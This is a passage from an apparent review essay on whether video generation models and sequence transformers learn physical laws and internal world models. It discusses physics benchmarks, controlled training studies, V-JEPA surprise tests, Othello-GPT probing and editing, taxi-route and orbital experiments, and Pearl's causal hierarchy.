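High scores can also mislead, because the tolerance differs from task to task. When water freezes in a straight-sided vessel, its height should grow by about 9 per cent, but water that froze without expanding would still get a physical score of 96. MiniMax H3, the model with the highest composite on the task, got 95.6. In the connected vessels, levels that differed by a tenth of the picture's height would still get about 95. These results show that the models draw plausible ice and roughly level water, but not that they capture the quantities. Similarly, Seedance's total of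 57.76 can't be read as the percentage of physics it gets right.

Gao and colleagues checked the software on 480 simple animations they had made to obey the relevant relationships. These averaged 97.5 for physics, so the method rarely penalises correct motion in clean pictures. Generated videos are harder to track, and tracking errors may account for some of their low scores. The test also left out several leading systems, including all versions of Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, Kling and Genie, and one of them might do much better.

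### Judges, reference footage and the eye

Most earlier evidence about physics in generated video comes from weaker methods. The most casual is to watch a clip and see whether it looks right. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes a basketball bouncing downstairs in a Veo 3 clip as respecting gravity, conserving momentum and deforming realistically on impact. The clip may well be impressive, but the description shows how loosely people use physical terms when judging by eye. Each stair reverses part of the ball's momentum, so only the combined momentum of the ball and the Earth is conserved, and nobody can measure that from a video.

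Realistic motion in a generated video can also come partly from the prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because it has captured the dynamics or because the prompt describes the fall. Measuring the motion helps distinguish these cases, since a prompt such as "the ball falls" doesn't specify how far the ball falls in each time interval.

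Many benchmarks replace the human viewer with a vision-language model. The model can judge any kind of scene, but its judgments are only as good as its understanding of physics. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4 per cent of questions about the objects in a video, but only 64.6 per cent of those about the physics. The questions can also be coarse. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't visibly break, including that objects shouldn't float or pass through one another. A video of the steadily sinking ball would probably get all five points.

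The measurements in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* put pairs of videos in the same order as a human rater 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent for a vision-language model that scored the physics directly. Two human raters agreed with each other 56.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that people are a poor standard for this task. The animations with known answers are better evidence that the measurements work.

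Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AxE*, show how an automatic rating of physical realism can reward a lack of motion. They tested twenty models, including Kling 4.0 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, on 1,103 recordings of people and simulated robots handling objects. Among other measures, they used an existing rating of "physical commonsense" from 1 to 5. Matrix-Game-2.0 and AlayaWorld received the highest ratings, 4.45 and 4.26, but their videos also contained the least motion, and a video in which hardly anything moves breaks few physical laws.

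Xu and colleagues calculate their own main score, Fidelity, by dividing each video into timed events and matching them with those in a real recording. If the real recording has three events, the generated video has four, and one pair agrees in both timing and content, Fidelity is 2 × 1/(3 + 4), or 29 out of 100. No model scored above 13.01. The models that work from a picture and a prompt scored between 39 and 53 on timing alone, so events often happened at about the right moment but weren't the right events. Another measure, Stability, compares a model's scores on related situations, such as wrapping a marker in a towel and wrapping it in paper. It is 1 if the model scores equally on both and 0 if it scores on only one. The highest value was 0.55.

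These results are the newest and include strong commercial models, but they provide little evidence about whether the models learn physical laws. Only 10 of the 981 pairs of situations change physical conditions such as friction or mass. The event descriptions also come from a vision-language model, and a second real recording of the same task might not score close to 100 if the person did things in a different order. The results are better evidence that a model which gets an action right in one setting often gets it wrong in a similar one.

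The Physics-IQ benchmark instead compares the generated video with footage of what really happened. According to Gao and colleagues, its scores measure similarity to the reference video rather than agreement with a law, and they depend on the quality and alignment of the references. Suppose a generated ball falls exactly as the law of gravity predicts but starts a tenth of a second late. Measured every tenth of a second over the first half-second, it is on average 25 centimetres away from the real ball. A ball that sinks at a steady 2 metres per second breaks the law but is on average only 15 centimetres away, so it would score better if judged by distance from the footage.

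### Models that saw nothing but simple mechanics

Tests of finished products can't show why the products fail, because the testers didn't control the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained their own video models on simulated clips in which a few known laws determine all the motion. A ball moves at constant velocity, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways falls in a curve. From the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocities, the model generates the other 29. Software then finds the balls by their colour and compares their velocities with those in the simulator.

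The models were almost perfect on new clips with sizes and speeds in the same range as the training clips. For motion at constant velocity, a model with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 clips had an error of 0.022. A model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on a flawless clip.

On sizes and speeds outside that range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data didn't reliably help. As the number of clips grew from 30,000 to 3 million, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A still larger model did no better. The law here is that a ball keeps its speed, and the three opening frames show that speed, so the model only had to continue the motion.

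Further experiments suggest that the models relied on similar training examples instead. Kang and colleagues trained one model on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then showed it balls at speeds in between. The generated balls drifted towards the slow or the fast group. When the researchers narrowed the gap in the training data, the model generated the intermediate speeds correctly. They trained another model on balls moving left and right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. Given a slower ball rolling to the right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. A model trained only on rightward motion never did this.

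Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. Velocity alone can't determine which example is closest, because a ball moving right at 2 is much nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left. To find out what else counts, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square, and a red square likewise became a ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 trials. From a series of such comparisons between features, they rank colour as the most important, followed by size, velocity and shape.

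This is close to the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted for networks that only register which things occur together. The model learned to associate red with balls and couldn't separate colour from shape. Nothing in its training required it to, since colour and shape always matched, but a person shown a blue ball wouldn't expect it to change shape.

The models did much better at combining familiar elements. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and sticks, which fall and knock into one another. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight. Kang and colleagues kept ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark the generated videos that looked physically wrong:

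| Combinations in training | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24 per cent of the new ones wrong, so model size also helped. Each combination added 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with its variety, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But results on familiar combinations barely changed, which suggests that variety accounted for most of the improvement. People also judged the videos by eye, so they could easily have missed a wrong speed.

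### How much the controlled test proves

The study's project page, also called *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, states that "Video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling." The evidence supports this only for models that were small by today's standards and trained only on a few moving shapes. Infinitely many rules fit every speed in the training data but differ beyond it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A model trained on thousands of kinds of motion might be more likely to learn the general rule.

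The result still weakens the first premise of the supporters' argument, that a system which predicts well must have encoded the dynamics behind its data. Kang and colleagues' models predicted almost perfectly within their training range without encoding a rule as simple as constant velocity, at least not in a form that worked outside that range. Low error on familiar cases is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the underlying physical law.

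Supporters can answer that a large enough collection of videos leaves little outside the range. If a model has seen balls at every ordinary speed, it only needs to fill in the gaps, which these models did well. The results on new combinations fit this answer, but the free-fall results don't. Falling objects must be among the most common sights in real footage, so missing examples can hardly be the whole explanation for why the eight models in the October 2026 exam got the distances badly wrong.

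The models' errors may come partly from ambiguity in the images. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the pixels didn't show clearly whether it would fit, and the model sometimes generated a plausible but wrong outcome. But on unfamiliar collisions, giving a model the initial positions and velocities as numbers, in addition to the frames, made the errors slightly larger, and a description in words made them much larger.

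World models give better results when they are trained without pictures. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of world model directly on the states of simulated objects, such as their positions and velocities, and had each predict 90 steps from its own output. On a task about a rotating body, the mean squared error was 0.084 for the recurrent model from Dreamer, 0.0012 for a diffusion model and about 0.0000001 for a model called MoSim. MoSim learns how fast the state is changing instead of the next state, and Newton's laws take the same form.

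Both sides can cite this result. No one wrote the laws of rotation into MoSim, so its accuracy shows that fitting parameters to data can produce extremely accurate physical predictions. But its designers chose a form that suits mechanics and specified which numbers were positions and which were velocities. That form also made it the worst of the four models at predicting the Atari games Boxing and Pong. Its errors grew exponentially over longer rollouts, so it hadn't recovered the exact law.

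Better training data can help ordinary video generators too. *PISA Experiments* (2025) reports on a generator that received extra training on two-second simulated clips of objects dropping onto a surface or a small pile. It became better at depicting falling objects in both simulated and real scenes, though it improved more in the simulated ones. This is good evidence that a generator can learn how objects fall from simulated clips. But the clips came from a physics engine whose programmers already knew the law, so the result doesn't show that the generator could have learned the same thing from ordinary video.

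### Surprise at impossible events

Generating a correct video is harder than noticing that something is wrong with one. Developmental psychologists rely on this difference when they test babies, who can't explain what they expect but tend to look longer at an event that seems impossible. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

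V-JEPA receives part of a clip and predicts the codes of the frames that follow. Its encoder then computes the codes of the actual frames, and the distance between the predicted and actual codes is the model's "surprise". The test uses pairs of clips that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but comes out on the other side in only one. The model is correct if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, such as 0.53 compared with 0.50 for the possible one. Guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA was trained only on natural videos, not on this task.

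V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. Networks with the same design but random parameters scored near chance, so the design alone doesn't explain the result. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models did only slightly better than the untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, was still right more than 70 per cent of the time on every property tested in IntPhys. These results are the best evidence in this area that a network can learn something about objects through prediction, without a designer building that knowledge in.

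A smaller version of V-JEPA learned some physical properties better than others. It scored 86 per cent on IntPhys for whether objects continue to exist, against 51 for untrained networks, and 98 per cent on GRASP for whether an unsupported object should fall, against 58. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, on whether solid objects can pass through one another, or on whether objects keep their colour. On gravity, it did better than them on GRASP but not on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video context that gave the best score for each model and property, so these scores reflect favourable conditions.

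A surprise score is less precise than a ratio of distances. It can show that a model predicts a ball will come out from behind a screen, but a model could pass every such test and still predict that the ball will fall at a constant speed. The results concern the kind of physics that babies know, so they aren't evidence that a network has learned Newton's laws.

The expectations also turned out to be fragile. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made the scenes more realistic, hid objects for longer, and sometimes moved the camera. They arranged the clips in sets of four so that superficial cues would cancel out. A ball that rolls straight on is possible if the path is clear and impossible if a brick lies in the way, while a ball that swerves is possible only with the brick. The percentages of correct answers fell sharply:

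| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2's result on the held-out set works out at 97 of 172 pairs correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. Its result on the main set is further from chance, but for that set Bordes and colleagues reported the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. People scored over 90 per cent, although they rated each clip without seeing its partner.

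These figures date from August 2025, and at least the language models in the table are now far behind the best ones. As they stand, the figures suggest that V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on IntPhys because it had learned expectations that held only in simple scenes. They also make it less clear that predicting abstract codes is the key, as Garrido and colleagues believe, because Cosmos did almost as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original test. Cosmos is a video generator that predicts the codes of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images.

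Garrido and colleagues offer several explanations for V-JEPA's trouble with collisions and solidity. Collisions may be too rare in the training videos, and the model processes only three or four seconds at a time. More varied footage and a longer memory could fix both problems, so neither would refute the supporters' claim. But they also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. If so, a model trained only on video will not learn some parts of physics, however much video is used.

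## What is found inside trained models

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on one test but near chance on a harder one, which shows that a high score is weak evidence of how a network makes its predictions. Good predictions can come from one coherent model of the situation, in which the network tracks every object and applies the same rules everywhere, or from many local rules of thumb that happen to cover the cases in the test.

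*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a rack with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the rack, still picks a legal one in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the game ends.

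Researchers can examine a network's internal activity or give it a task on which rules of thumb would fail. The clearest results come from board games and street maps, where researchers know the correct internal state exactly. These results are only indirect evidence about models trained on video.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

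In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, and the network learned to predict the next square. The data contained no description of the board, colours or rules.

The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy made errors 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen.

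The researchers then trained 64 probes, one per square, to predict from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

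A probe of the second kind leaves two doubts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises one in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, which is that a powerful probe may be working out the board itself. It could learn to do this even if the network's activity held only a compressed list of moves. The other doubt is that the network might contain the information without using it.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the board that the probe decoded from the network's activity. They took a position, chose a square, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe classified the square as, say, black instead of white. They repeated this in several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise draw on activity that still reflected the original board. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so the network should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.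 If that board allowed ten moves, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone.

The edits worked equally well, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, for boards that no legal game can reach. The network therefore can't have copied the answer from a similar game.

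In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that hears games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. Someone finds a grid of seeds on the windowsill that matches the board. The match suggests that the crow is keeping track of the game, but the evidence is much stronger if someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

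Editing is stronger evidence than probing because it answers both doubts. The predicted moves changed after the edit, so the network was using what the probe had found. And if the probe had only been decoding a list of moves, editing that list would be unlikely to produce the right predictions for a board with exactly one disc changed. For a state to be grounded, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that training kept it because of the information it carries. A probe can't show this, but an edit can at least show that the state affects predictions in a way that could explain why training kept it.

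### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to predict the wrong property, disc colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT labels discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that.

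Linear probes for colour were right on about 75 per cent of squares, roughly what they would score by recognising the empty squares and guessing the rest. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent. Editing also became simpler, since adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner or remove the disc. There were 0.10 errors per position after changing the owner and 0.02 after removing the disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edits.

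This result largely removes the worry about powerful probes, since a weighted sum is far too simple to work out dozens of captures from a list of moves. The first study hadn't impressed Mitchell, but this one did, especially after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. The result also shows that when a probe finds nothing, the network may still hold the information in terms the researchers didn't think of.

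*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With enough training data, all seven almost always predicted a legal next move. The researchers also used a simple mapping to align one model's internal activity with another's, after which the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent.

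The replication shows that good play doesn't depend on one particular design. It is weaker evidence for an internal board than the edits are, because two networks that both stored the list of moves would also resemble each other.

### A bag of heuristics

Mitchell describes a 2024 report by a group of student researchers who examined how Othello-GPT computes its representation of the board. They found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One unit in the network roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 captures B4 and C4 if the same player holds D4. It can be wrong if the move captured discs in another direction. Other rules then correct the mistake, and the rules added together nearly always give the right board.

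Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She thinks a world model should capture something causal, and accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation does. But she also thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use, and that a bag of heuristics is neither. A person who knows Othello could play on a ten-by-ten board, where rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 would not help. She suspects people form abstract models partly because they can't remember thousands of special rules. She concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

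The heuristics and the board are compatible, because the rules describe how the network computes the board and the edits show that it uses the result. The form of the rules may also come partly from the transformer's design. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to replay the game move by move, as a person would. An Othello game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it has to compute much of the board in parallel. Even an exact method that checked every square at once might look like a collection of local rules to someone examining one unit at a time. The larger board isn't quite a fair test either, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares.

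Some networks do more than match patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela internally represents good future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. A set of rules about the current board wouldn't need to represent later moves.

Mitchell's worry about unfamiliar cases is still reasonable. If each rule covers a small region, a network can be right throughout the range its training covered and wrong just outside it. Othello-GPT rarely encounters cases outside that range, because random games cover the possibilities so widely.

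### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues looked for such cases on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into lists of directions, each giving a start, a destination, and then moves such as north or east. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

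All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. For pairs of places the first model hadn't seen together, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then tested whether the model treats an intersection the same way regardless of the route taken to it. Suppose two taxis reach one intersection by different streets and have the same destination. Both can take the same routes from there, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. A score of 1 means that it always does. The researchers also tested how the model handles detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones that kept the destination reachable.

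| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Same place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, half of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 97% |

Even rare detours disrupted the first model. When 1 per cent of turns were replaced, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and when 10 per cent were replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. A probe could read the taxi's location from the model even though the model didn't use that information consistently, so a probe's success doesn't show that a model relies on what the probe finds.

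Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's directions. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could explain a direction. The map from the third model, the best of the three, still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so a few random mistakes couldn't account for the model's map.

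However, an incoherent map doesn't always lead to failure in practice. The third model's map was incoherent, yet the model handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. What the models learned also depended heavily on their data. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random routes consist mostly of them. Likewise, in Othello, the network trained on random games passed these tests and one trained on championship games failed them. This is fairly encouraging for the learnability claim, since more varied data produced better models with no change in the training objective. But it also means that recordings of competent behaviour, which make up most of the data people have, may be poor material for learning how a world works.

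### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained network assumes when it learns something new. Any small set of examples fits many rules, so a learner's guesses about the remaining cases show which rules it favours. Statisticians call this preference its inductive bias. A student who thinks about orbits in Newton's terms should need very few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on mass, position and velocity.

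Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it hadn't seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then gave it 100 small new tasks, each to compute a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

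In a further test, they trained the network to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

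The comparison with Newton's law puts the network at some disadvantage. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which a network that sees only positions can hardly infer because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Acceleration would have been a fairer target. But the difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions.

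Training also didn't require the network to represent force. An orbit can be predicted from its shape, as Kepler did before Newton, so a good summary of shapes is enough for low error. The result shows that nearly perfect prediction didn't lead this network to a reusable law, but not that a network can't learn gravity. Kang and colleagues' video models likewise predicted well by copying similar training cases. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built in his laws of motion. That supports the sceptics who think statistical learning needs added structure, at least for this kind of knowledge.

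Tests on Othello gave a similar result. When a network trained to predict moves was then trained to output the whole board, its board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. Training a transformer on Othello didn't make it more likely to treat identical boards alike in new tasks. It scored 0.703 on this measure, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that started from random parameters.

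This is consistent with the editing experiments, which show that a represented board controls the moves the network was trained to predict. The later tests measure whether further training will use that board for another purpose, and often it doesn't. They matter more to the question of whether prediction provides a foundation for knowledge, because a foundation should support more than the task that produced it.

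### Physical quantities in video models

Researchers have recently begun to look for position, velocity and similar quantities inside models that learn from images. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. They report that probes can recover physical quantities from its latent states, although the training objective does not include them. A later study with the same probing method, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), shows that the type of probe matters. In an environment with two rooms, a change to the training made positions harder for a linear probe to recover but easier for a small neural network, meaning that the latent states contained better information about position but encoded it less linearly.

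*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) examined video networks layer by layer, using clips of a ball with precisely controlled velocity and acceleration. Physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers and faded towards the output. Acceleration became readable at the same stage as velocity, so the network didn't seem to derive one from the other. It also didn't seem to reuse its encoding of a ball's direction to distinguish possible from impossible events, since the two lay in almost unrelated parts of its activity. These findings fit several specialised mechanisms better than a single physics engine.

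*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes can tell physically plausible clips from implausible ones using the internal states of three video generators. On average, the probes do better with these generators than with V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE, which were built to represent video. A generator that draws a ball falling at the wrong rate may therefore still represent something about what is physically plausible. The researchers also corrupted parts of the network during generation to find out which parts matter for plausibility. But they used a probe to judge plausibility, and corrupting a part is much cruder than changing one chosen quantity.

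For all these models, finding information in the latent state does not show that the model uses it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could read a physical parameter from each model's latent state, and whether the model's forecasts depended on that parameter. Some parameters passed only the first test and others passed only the second, so a list of what probes can read is a poor guide to what a world model uses. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) reports only statistical associations between internal codes and physical conditions. It leaves for later the experiments that would vary mass, friction or gravity while keeping the scene's appearance the same.

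Fewer studies actually edit a model's internal activity. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this with VideoMAE, but there VideoMAE encodes clips and doesn't simulate a future. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) reviews this work and cites a result by Zhang that is closer to Othello-GPT, in which edits along directions found by probes changed the predictions of learned simulators. It summarizes physical information in these models as readable and "sometimes functionally used".

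Researchers have thus repeated much of the Othello work on reading a network's state and have started on changing it. A full equivalent would use a case like the bouncing ball from the first section. At 0.2 seconds the ball is at 0.60 metres and moving down at 2 metres per second, so in the next frame it is at 0.35 metres. If researchers found the velocity inside the network and set it to zero, the ball should instead be at 0.55 metres in the next frame, as it would be if a tap had stopped it. They could then try velocities that never occurred in training, as Li and colleagues tried impossible boards. Such a result would be far better evidence that the network has a state behind its pixels than a painted wall is. The experiment requires access to the network's activity, so people who can only play with Genie can't do it.

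### Several mechanisms in one network

Othello-GPT seems to use both a board-based calculation and a shortcut to find legal moves. If it always worked out the board first, the board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this usually holds early in the game, but from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the right board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet the network still uses the board late in the game. Editing its internal representation of the board at that stage cut the average number of errors in predicting legal moves for the edited board from 1.988 to 0.112.

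Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is normal. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model connects different appearances of one thing, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it tracks facts about the world and how they change. At the highest, it replaces memorised facts with a compact principle that connects them, as Freeborn's network did when it learned to add remainders. Models that reach the higher levels still use memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb.

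If they are right, the question "Does it have a world model?" often has no single answer, even for one network, and whether a world model would amount to understanding is a further question. It is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task, and over what range of cases. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that controls its moves, but late in the game it can also choose moves without one. The taxi's location can be read from the taxi model's internal state, but the model doesn't use it consistently after a wrong turn. A video model might likewise track a ball's velocity while the ball is visible, then copy old frames when it goes behind a screen.

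This makes both simple positions harder to defend. A network found to use a heuristic may still have a model of the situation, but even a network known to have such a model may not use it next time. The second possibility is more troubling for people who rely on these systems, because they can't tell from a correct prediction which mechanism produced it.

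## Whether prediction captures cause and effect

A network could track everything in a scene with one reliable mechanism and still be wrong about what causes what. The same recordings often fit several causal explanations equally well, and then a better network won't help. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes this the basis of an objection to machine learning in general. He sorts questions into three levels:

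- *Association:* what does seeing one thing tell us about another? Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- *Intervention:* what happens if someone sets a variable from outside? A shop that wants to double a price can't simply look up what it sold at that price before, because it may have had special reasons for charging so much.
- *Counterfactuals:* what would have happened if something had been different? Someone whose headache has gone may wonder whether the aspirin cured it.

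Pearl writes the first two levels as P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a value that someone has set. He holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so passive observation can't reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". He puts deep learning on the lowest level, with ordinary curve-fitting.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) consider systems in which a mechanism computes each variable from its causes and some background chance. The systems have finitely many variables with finitely many values, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. The paper proves that for every such system, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Almost every system also has a counterpart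 that responds identically to every intervention but differs on some counterfactual. The exceptions have zero probability under any smooth distribution over systems.

Video appears to meet the theorem's conditions, since a digital clip has finitely many pixels and its events happen in order. But the theorem applies only to observations on their own. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations combined with assumptions about the mechanisms can still answer many causal questions.

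### A lamp and a ball

Suppose a network trains on clips of a lamp and a ball on a ledge. In each clip the lamp either lights or stays dark, and the ball either drops or stays put:

| | Ball drops | Ball stays |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 45% | 5% |
| Lamp off | 5% | 45% |

The ball drops in 90 per cent of the clips with the lamp on. The light may release a catch, in which case the lamp causes the drop. Or a hidden timer may control both the lamp and the ball, one of which occasionally misfires. If someone switches the lamp on by hand, the ball will drop 90 per cent of the time in the first case. In the second, switching the lamp on doesn't affect the timer, so the ball still drops half the time.

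Both explanations give every clip the same probability, so they have the same loss, and more clips won't change that. The order of events helps a little. If the lamp always lights first, the falling ball can't have switched it on. But a hidden timer could also light the lamp first.

Switching the lamp on from outside in 20 trials would show whether the lamp or the timer causes the ball to drop. The ball should drop about 18 times if the lamp is the cause and about 10 times if the timer is. If the timer is the cause, 18 or more drops would happen in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20 trials.

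A model fitted to those trials is still a probability distribution with fitted parameters, and only the source of the data has changed. A world model trained on recorded actions can likewise learn from data about interventions, so a statistical model can represent more than correlations. Pearl can accept this, since he says that randomised trials can supply interventional probabilities, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the second level. His objection is serious for models trained on passive video, but it doesn't apply to statistical models in general.

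Even ordinary video records some interventions, such as people flipping switches and pushing things off tables. If someone flips the switch for reasons unconnected with the timer, the clip is nearly as good as a trial. But such clips aren't labeled, so the network would have to learn which ones they are.

### When recorded actions mislead

Recorded actions don't always count as interventions either. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives three standard conditions under which they do. The recorded outcome must be the one that would have followed if someone had set the same action from outside. Given what the model can see, the choice of action must carry no further information about what each action would lead to. Every action the model will have to evaluate in a given situation must also have some chance of occurring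 in the data in that situation.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example where the second condition fails. A quarter of a population has an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people have high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe a drug. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

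A model given only prescriptions and outcomes would therefore recommend a harmful policy. Adding each patient's blood pressure to the same records is enough to predict how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug. All those with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75 per cent of the population, would survive, as would about 1.6 per cent of the rest, for a total of 25 per cent. The prediction is correct because blood pressure was the only patient characteristic that affected the doctors' prescriptions.

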